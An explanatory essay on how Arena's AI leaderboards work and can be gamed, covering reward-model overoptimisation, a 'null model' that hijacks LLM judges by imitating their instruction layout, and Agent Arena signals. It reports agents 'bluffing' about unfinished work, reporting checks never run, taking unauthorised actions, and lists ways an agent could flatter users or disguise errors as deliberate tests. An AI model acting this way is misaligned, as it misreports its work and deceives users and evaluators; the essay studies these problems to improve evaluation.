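Arena's version of such a program, AutoEval, went live on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and gives the answer a number. To score a new model, Arena takes prompts from live battles, each with one of the answers it received, has the new model answer the same prompts, and compares the two answers' numbers. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to answers instead of models, to turn each difference into a split vote. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher number 73% of a vote and the other 27%. Arena adds these fractional votes to visitors' votes on other models and runs the usual fit. A new model gets its score in under an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted to update it.

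Arena reports that the reward model for text predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5. But if voters favour a confident tone over correct facts, a model that predicts their votes perfectly will score answers the same way. Training on votes alone can make AutoEval as good a proxy for quality as the votes themselves, but no better.

### What the 0.98 correlation covers

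To check AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released afterwards. The training data included no votes on those models, so this was a fair test of prediction. The correlation between the AutoEval ranking and the later live ranking was above 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order.

A correlation of 0.98 still allows errors that matter near the top. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, AutoEval's scores could typically be off by 10 points and still reach that correlation. Arena's test of how often AutoEval picked the better of two models is more informative. Among more than 40 models, it was right over 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. In November 2026, neighbours among the top twenty were about 2 points apart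 on average, so AutoEval could reliably rank the first model above the twentieth, but not above the third.

The more serious limit is that developers had probably not tuned any of these models to score well on AutoEval, which wasn't yet public for most of the period. In models built for other purposes, the features that the reward model scores highly tend to appear alongside the features that people like. A developer who searches for high AutoEval scores will find better answers, but will also find answers that the reward model overrates.

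Suppose AutoEval's error for a model has a standard deviation of 5 points, which roughly fits Arena's results. If a developer tries 100 equally good variants whose errors are independent, the best AutoEval score will be about 13 points too high, enough to raise the model around six places. Variants of one model probably share some of their errors, which would reduce the gain. Testing all 100 with AutoEval, one after another, would take about four days. With human voters, 100 variants at 3,000 votes each would need 300,000 battles, or 15% of the 2 million monthly votes that LMArena reported when it launched its paid evaluations.

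When a developer picks the variant with the highest score, part of that score may be luck. New human votes remove the luck that came from earlier voters, but scoring the variant again with AutoEval repeats most of AutoEval's error, because the same reward model makes the same mistake. Live votes eventually correct the public score, but the launch-day announcement may rely on AutoEval alone.

How much this matters depends on who can submit models to AutoEval and how often. Arena doesn't specify either in its description of the system, though it recommends AutoEval for picking the most promising models out of a large pool. Limiting access would protect AutoEval only partly, because a developer can train its own reward model on the votes and conversations Arena has released, and a reward model trained on similar data will probably share some of AutoEval's errors.

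### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The classic experiment on this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI. They wanted to optimize a language model against a reward model and check at every stage whether people would prefer the results. Asking people that often would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It picked the better answer from each pair, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices.

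The researchers then pushed the language model towards answers that a small reward model scored highly. In one method, best-of-n, the language model wrote n answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted score. In the other, reinforcement learning, they adjusted the language model itself to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Both the predicted and the true scores rose at first, but then the true score levelled off and fell while the predicted score kept rising. The true score rose further before falling when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

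For best-of-n, the true gain closely followed

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is how fast the answers improve at the start, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain is largest when d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is zero. With best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. If α were four times β, the gain would peak when the developer picked the best of about 150 answers. With the best of 22,000, it would be a quarter below its peak.

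At the start of this curve, the predicted and true scores rise together, so measuring their correlation there would reveal no problem. Arena's 0.98 describes that starting point. The experiment gives a reason to expect a peak for AutoEval too, but it can't show where, because it used a model in place of people and AutoEval learned from far more data.

LMArena tested reward models more realistically by using them to train language models, then collecting 12,190 blind human votes on about a dozen of the results. Among the best reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a static test of how well a reward model picks the better answer, tended to produce worse language models. A dozen models is a small sample for a correlation, but the result fits the same pattern, in which a reward model's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to what happens when a language model is trained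 against its scores.

The problem also affects image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained them on two kinds of reward, one for images that people are expected to like and one for images that match the prompt. With either reward, the generators could produce unrealistic or poor images that scored highly, and combining the two helped only partly.

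Training on predicted preferences can also work well. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an image model, on 5 million Arena votes together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The model reached second place on the live image ranking, so people preferred the results too, and training had apparently stopped before the point where more of it would make people like the results less. This shows developers that training on past votes can raise a model's rank, but it's impossible to tell from the votes how much of the gain came from better pictures and how much from appeal.

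### Answers written for the judge

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary chatbot that needs no training on votes, and developers often use one to check their progress. But the judge receives its instructions and the answers as a single piece of text, so an answer can interfere with the judging.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same useless answer to every prompt. The answer imitated the layout of the judging model's instructions, so the judge misidentified the text to assess. The researchers then improved the answer by random search on public prompts, without using the benchmarks' own questions. The null model won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrected for answer length, and scored 83% on ArenaHard. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text did not reliably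 stop it.

A tenant who asked for a letter and received that text would reject it at a glance. The clearest advantage of human voters is that they can recognize gibberish, even if they may misjudge two plausible letters. AutoEval should also be less exposed to this trick because its reward model scores each answer separately and doesn't follow written instructions about how to compare them. Other strange texts might still earn high scores, but the null model would fall to the bottom of the live list as soon as people voted.

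LLM judges also tend to favour their own writing, a subtler bias that later work has examined. In September 2026 Arena reported that judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. A developer could exploit this by training its model to write like the judge.

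Part of the measured bias may come from judges' mistakes rather than favouritism. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) point out that a judge that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer for that reason. They compare a judge's mistaken votes for itself with its mistaken votes for other models' answers, and estimate that allowing for such mistakes could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. The cause makes little difference to a ranking, because a wrong answer that the judge prefers gains votes either way.

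### Voters, judges and answer keys compared

| Method | Would the same answers get the same result again? | Cost of another judgement | Do its errors stay fixed? | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's voters | Often not, since the next voter may disagree | A visitor's time and a place in a battle | Slips vary, but shared tastes last | Votes and conversations from its own models' battles |
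| Reward model | Yes | A little computing | Yes, until someone retrains it | A score for any answer, if it has access |
| LLM judge | Usually | One request to a chatbot | Yes, until someone changes the judge or its instructions | A verdict on any answer, often with reasons |
| Static benchmark | Yes | A little computing | Yes, until someone corrects the answer key | Which answers earn marks, if it has the questions |

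Repeatability is useful to an honest researcher testing whether a change helped, and just as useful to someone looking for a judge's mistakes. A developer can add a sentence to an answer, run the automatic judge again, and keep the sentence if the score rises. With human voters, the developer would need about 10,000 votes to tell a 51% win rate from an even one.

Human voting resists gaming partly because votes are slow and expensive to collect. If a laboratory could buy unlimited votes overnight, it could search for the crowd's weaknesses much as it searches for a reward model's. Voters would still reject nonsense, but where most of them share a preference, such as for longer answers, they would be little harder to exploit than a reward model that predicts their votes well.

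Static benchmarks also have errors that don't change. But unless the questions have leaked, a developer can raise a model's score only by making it answer more questions correctly or by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

These differences suggest using automatic scores early and human votes for the public ranking. Arena already replaces AutoEval scores as votes come in, and it says it has to keep training its reward model because preferences and models change. Retraining also removes some old errors, especially if the new data include votes on models that the previous version overrated. Publishing both scores permanently would also help. If a model's AutoEval score were 30 points above its live score, readers would have reason to suspect that its developer had tuned it to the predictor.

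### Scoring agents by what happens

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which records how real tasks turn out. It is one of Arena's newer rankings that use neither battles nor predicted votes. It ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search or a computer's command line. An agent may take dozens of steps, and few visitors would read the full records of two agents to compare them.

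As Arena (2026) explains, the site picks the main model for each session at random and calculates

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

If users confirm success in 66% of one model's tasks and 60% across all models, that model's effect is 6 percentage points. Because the choice of model is random, a developer can't arrange for its model to receive easier tasks. The data included 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch. Arena calculated five such effects and averaged them. The last column below lists ways a developer might raise each effect without making the agent more useful.

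| Signal at launch | What counted in the agent's favour | Possible gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click was approval | Presenting unfinished work as finished |
| Praise and complaints | The user's messages contained more praise than complaint | Flattering the user or inviting thanks |
| Steerability | The user accepted a fix after correcting the agent | Leaving easy mistakes for the user to find |
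| Recovery from command errors | A working command soon followed a failed one | Running a trivial command after each failure |
| Invented tools | The agent never called a tool that didn't exist | Using tools as little as possible |

Averaging makes it harder to win through one trick, but a developer can still work on whichever signal is easiest to improve. If all five signals count equally on the same scale, gaining 10 points by avoiding invented tools raises the average as much as gaining 10 points by completing more tasks.

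Two of the signals had faults, which Arena repaired in the autumn. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes nine when the user complains, while another makes two and fixes one. The original steerability score was 90% for the first and 50% for the second, although the second gave its user far less trouble. Since 30 September, Arena has counted every turn it can judge, so an agent also gets credit for getting things right the first time.

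The score for command errors had a similar flaw, since it ignored sessions without errors and counted any later success as a recovery, even an unrelated one. On 12 October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. This fixes the old flaw, but agents may be able to improve the new score by running extra commands that are unlikely to fail. An agent that fails on two commands out of 20 has a failure rate of 10%, and could halve it by running 20 more that list files. Arena also had an LLM judge decide what counts as a failure, taking into account the purpose of each command. An agent might escape blame by describing its errors as deliberate tests. Arena presented both changes as corrections to its measurements, not as responses to cheating, and it revised the signals again on 18 November.

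Unfinished work is the hardest problem, because users can only judge what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Training an agent to win more approvals could encourage bluffing. Since 8 October Arena has published a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, that measures deceptive completion, unauthorised actions and false attribution. Even leading models sometimes reported checks they had never run. These false reports are easier to catch than a letter that cites the wrong law, because the session's record shows which commands the agent ran.

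## Whether competing for rank still improves models

An agent that learns to win approvals may finish more of its work or only claim to have finished it, and its score rises either way. Once developers compete for any arena score, a higher score may likewise not mean a better model. If it still does, models that climb the rankings should also do well on tests their developers couldn't prepare for, keep their paying customers, and please people who have never visited the arena. Gaming would show up as a developer's rank rising over time while these other measures stay flat.

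### Rank and independent tests

New, private tests make the fairest comparison because no developer can have trained on them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a set of such tests built from research papers. Rankings on these tests had a rank correlation of up to 0.70 with Arena's. This is substantial agreement, given that the tasks are putting passages in order or predicting what comes next, which few Arena visitors request.

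LLM judges agree only moderately with Arena's voters. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a judge ranked models by comparing each one with a single reference model. The judge and Arena's voters put about 74% of pairs in the same order, averaged over many choices of reference (a Kendall's tau of 0.48). The judge was about 95% consistent with itself, so inconsistency in its judgments doesn't explain the disagreement. But LLM judges have preferences too, and we can't tell from the 74% figure which of the two rankings is closer to quality.

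*DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two static benchmarks for AI research assistants correlated negatively with Arena's search ranking, meaning that systems with higher benchmark scores tended to rank lower in Arena. This is weak evidence against Arena because the comparison seems to cover only six systems. Two random rankings of six systems typically have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero, so a negative value is easy to get by chance. The paper's own automatic test reached a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's ranking, which is the value for six systems when the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair.

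Published correlations may also overstate how well Arena agrees with other tests. The private tests and *DR-Arena* both used Arena's ranking to check that they worked. A researcher whose new test contradicts Arena has some reason to revise the test before publishing.

Even a perfect test of quality could drift away from Arena's ranking without any gaming. In the earlier model, where a score is the sum of quality, appeal and noise,

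correlation of score with quality = √(expected share of a lead due to quality)

If quality varies as much as appeal and noise together, the correlation between arena score and quality is 0.71. If the spread of quality halves, the correlation drops to 0.45. A falling correlation is therefore weak evidence of gaming when the leading models are converging in quality.

### Rank and use

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched Arena's scores with traffic from January 2025 to September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, usually for a fee. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens.

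A band of 150 points is wide. The leader would beat a model at the bottom of it 70% of the time, and in November 2026 the whole top twenty fitted into 39 points. So the figure shows that OpenRouter's customers mostly avoid models far down Arena's list, but not whether they prefer the third model to the fifteenth. Customers may also choose a model because Arena ranks it highly, so use would follow rank even if rank were a poor guide to quality. Price also affects which models get used, and software picks the model automatically for some of the traffic.

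Returning customers would be better evidence, since they have experienced the consequences of using a model's answers. Token counts don't distinguish returning customers from new ones, and give extra weight to long-winded models and long tasks.

### Before and after optimisation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests the effect of optimisation on static benchmarks. The researchers estimated the same models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that developers optimise for and ten that they don't. They put both estimates on one scale by adding a shared benchmark to each set, and repeated the calculation with 20 different shared benchmarks. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers optimise for, which the researchers call a small difference. Developers' work on those nine may have improved the models generally, or the other ten may be similar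 enough that the same tuning raised scores on them too.

Evidence closer to Arena is less reassuring. Singh and colleagues' training experiment and the gap between Llama 4 Maverick's two versions suggest that a developer can raise a model's arena results without a matching gain elsewhere. Neither shows how much of an ordinary rise in rank comes from such arena-specific improvement.

Rankings from other voters, such as Prolific's panel and Showdown's users, each cover a single period, so they don't show whether Arena's list has moved further from other people's preferences as developers have learned to compete on it.

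Comparing Arena's early lists with its recent ones wouldn't settle this either, because too much else has changed. Singh and colleagues observed that developers of proprietary models tended to score higher, and that scores appeared to rise with the number of models a developer released and the number of battles its models played. More exposure to Arena may have helped these developers, but companies that release many models also have more money and computing power, which would improve their models anyway. Chen and colleagues found that voters were harder to satisfy in 2024 than in 2023, and over the same period the site kept adjusting how often it drew each model.

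*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from Singh and colleagues' audit that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. The point about long tasks is fair, since battles mostly end after one exchange. But the audit doesn't support the claim about persuasion, because it mainly examined private testing and unequal access to data and didn't compare persuasive answers with useful ones.

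### The race to overtake

Since the data leave so much open, it helps to work out what developers have reason to do. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study a competition on a static benchmark in which each developer has a model of fixed quality and decides only how much to tune it for the test:

payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the tuning

Suppose developer A's model is slightly better than developer B's, first place is worth 100 more than second, and B could overtake A with tuning that costs 10. B tunes and takes the lead. A then tunes just enough to retake it, and they keep responding to each other until B would have to spend more than 100 to get ahead. B then stops tuning. A no longer needs its own tuning, so it stops too, and B could again take the lead by spending 10. Whatever the two choose, at least one would do better by changing its choice,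 so this game has no equilibrium.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt proved that a lasting outcome, or equilibrium, exists only if no developer would profit from tuning its model to overtake the next one up. In that equilibrium nobody tunes at all, and the models rank in order of quality. Overtaking takes less tuning when scores are close, and a big prize for first place makes it worthwhile. The top of Arena's list seems to have both close scores and a big prize, so it may have no equilibrium.

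Their remedy is for the organiser to give every model the same tuning before the test. The first training steps bring the easiest gains, so once every model has had them, a developer benefits little from adding more. The researchers tried this with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. Without shared tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, the estimated number of extra steps needed rose to 384,668. This estimate relies on extending fitted curves to more than a hundred times the 3,000 steps in the experiment, so it indicates a very large number rather than a precise one.

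The proof assumes that a weaker model needs more and more extra tuning to keep up as the target score rises. The researchers checked this assumption within one family of models, using size as a stand-in for quality. Models from rival companies, which are trained differently, may not follow this pattern.

An arena could copy the idea by training every model on the same past conversations before its first battle. But companies would have to let the arena retrain their models, and voters would be ranking versions that nobody could use. Releasing the same data to all developers, as Dominguez-Olmedo proposed, is more practical but weaker, since each developer could decide how much to train on it.

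Because quality is fixed in this game, the result shows when developers have a reason to spend money on the test itself, but not whether competition also pushes them to build better models.

### Investment in different skills

In Raman and colleagues' analysis, developers can improve their models by dividing their investment among skills such as coding and creative writing, and some developers are better than others at turning money into a given skill. A developer's payoff is its model's average win rate, weighted by how much each skill counts, minus the cost. A slightly better model wins slightly more often even if its rank stays the same, so overtaking a rival changes the payoff less abruptly than it would if the payoff depended on rank. An equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

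When all developers are equally good at building every skill, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same kind of model. If their strengths differ, they may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete over two equally weighted skills, and each gets four times as much from investing in its strong skill as in its weak one. Each invests only in its strong skill, winning two thirds of its battles there and losing two thirds in the other. Any small extra amount spent on the weak skill would earn back only half its cost.

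Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In a second example, two developers use very different methods but end up with almost identical balances of skills, because the same weights favor the same balance for both.

The researchers followed 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena's lists from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth model shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the crowding isn't only due to large companies entering more models.

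Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next top model gained about 4.8 more points there. Luck alone can produce this pattern, because an unlucky score for the old model exaggerates both the gap and the later improvement. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers corrected for this.

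Some differences between developers lasted. After the researchers adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category showed either a relative strength in every quarter or a relative weakness in every quarter. Cohere's models kept a relative advantage in creative writing, and Anthropic's stayed relatively weak on English prompts. On average, two developers' profiles were no more alike than randomly shuffled ones would be. But the differences between developers grew at first and then shrank, so the data don't rule out slow convergence.

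OpenRouter's traffic also spread out between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number of models in use, which gives more weight to models with a larger share of tokens, grew by a factor of 2.4, and the number of developers grew by a factor of 2.7. Raman and colleagues find this encouraging because customers may find different models useful for different things. It could also mean that customers find the models interchangeable and buy whichever is cheapest at the time.

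All the scores in this study come from Arena's own votes, so a model that catches up in creative writing may have become a better writer, or its developer may have learned what Arena's visitors like to read. The researchers warn that they haven't shown that the ranking caused any of these changes. Companies that read the same research and hire one another's staff might have converged without it. Whatever the cause, smaller gaps make it easier to overtake a rival, which strengthens the incentive that Chen, Zhang and Hardt describe.

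### When a win rate rewards sameness

*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) begins with users who switch between models, perhaps using one for code and another for letters. These users gain most when each model excels at something. A developer judged by win rate gains less from excelling, because a much better answer earns the same vote as a slightly better one.

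In their example, an existing model gives answers worth 5 on each of two tasks, and a new model has a fixed total value to divide between the tasks. For each task, the user picks one of the two models, usually but not always the better one, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column shows the user's expected value, calculated with the same formula.

| Newcomer's value on the two tasks | Newcomer's average win rate | Average value the user gets |
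|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 6.4 |

A developer with 12 units to spend wins far more often with the even split, but the user would be much better off with the specialist. With only 8 units, the specialist wins more often and also serves the user better. The pull towards all-rounders therefore applies to strong newcomers. In this example the researchers' theorems guarantee an even split at 20 units or more and rule it out at 10 or fewer. (The third row also shows that a mediocre newcomer can do harm, because without it the user would have got 5.)

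They propose multiplying each win by the value of the winning answer, which users could rate from 1 to 10. The specialist with 12 units would then outscore the all-rounder. But this would bring back the inconsistent grading that comparisons were meant to avoid, and users could reward flattery with high ratings as easily as with votes.

The argument also assumes that users have several models at hand and choose among them fairly well. Someone with a single subscription would get an average of 6 from either the specialist or the all-rounder, but would probably prefer the all-rounder because the specialist gives them nothing half the time. Choosing well does seem to win more votes. Donahue and Raghavan note that Arena has reported a higher score for Max, its system for sending each prompt to a suitable model, than for any individual model.

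Raghavan had earlier reached a more hopeful result in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), which showed that competing for customers gives producers an incentive to offer something new and so favours diverse models. Developers on Arena face both pressures because they want to sell their models and rank highly. The lasting differences in Arena's data fit market pressure, and their recent decline fits pressure from a shared ranking, but either could have other causes.

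### Arena's customers

Arena earns its money from companies affected by its decisions about how often a model appears, how private testing works and when a score becomes public. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and analyses how a customer's models perform with Arena's visitors. By December, sales were running at $30 million a year, and by June 2026 they had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy laboratory could cut its spending quickly. Sacra infers from the fast growth that a few large customers supplied most of the early revenue.

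This money could affect the ranking without anyone tampering with votes. Arena might hesitate to cap private testing, for example, if its largest customers objected. The service may also help customers win votes. In a January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company said that OpenAI, Google and xAI all used its evaluations to improve their models for users' preferences. A developer that can't afford the service learns less about what the same voters prefer.

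TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast episode with two of Arena's founders, discussed how a benchmark can be neutral when the companies it ranks are also its "backers". The laboratories appear to be customers rather than owners, since the investors listed in SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) are venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm.

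The best case for Arena's defence, called "structural neutrality", is that visitors' votes and a known formula produce the scores, which leaves Arena's staff little room to favour a customer. Arena also denies favouring any developer. The unequal testing and exposure that Singh and colleagues documented came before the paid service, so its sales can't have caused them.

The votes and the formula protect the calculation better than they protect the rules around it, such as those on private testing. Arena has a commercial reason to be fair, because laboratories would pay less for evaluations from a site that nobody trusted. But a loss of trust would take time to reduce its income, while a large customer could leave at once. Arena also has a more direct conflict of interest because its own product, Max, competes in the ranking it runs.

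Other arenas depend on the same customers. Sacra estimates that Design Arena reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from frontier laboratories that pay for private evaluations, preference data and benchmarking on launch day. Visitors vote for free, and the companies most willing to pay for the results are the ones whose models are ranked. An arena could make this conflict of interest easier to judge by disclosing which ranked developers are customers and how many battles each customer's models received.
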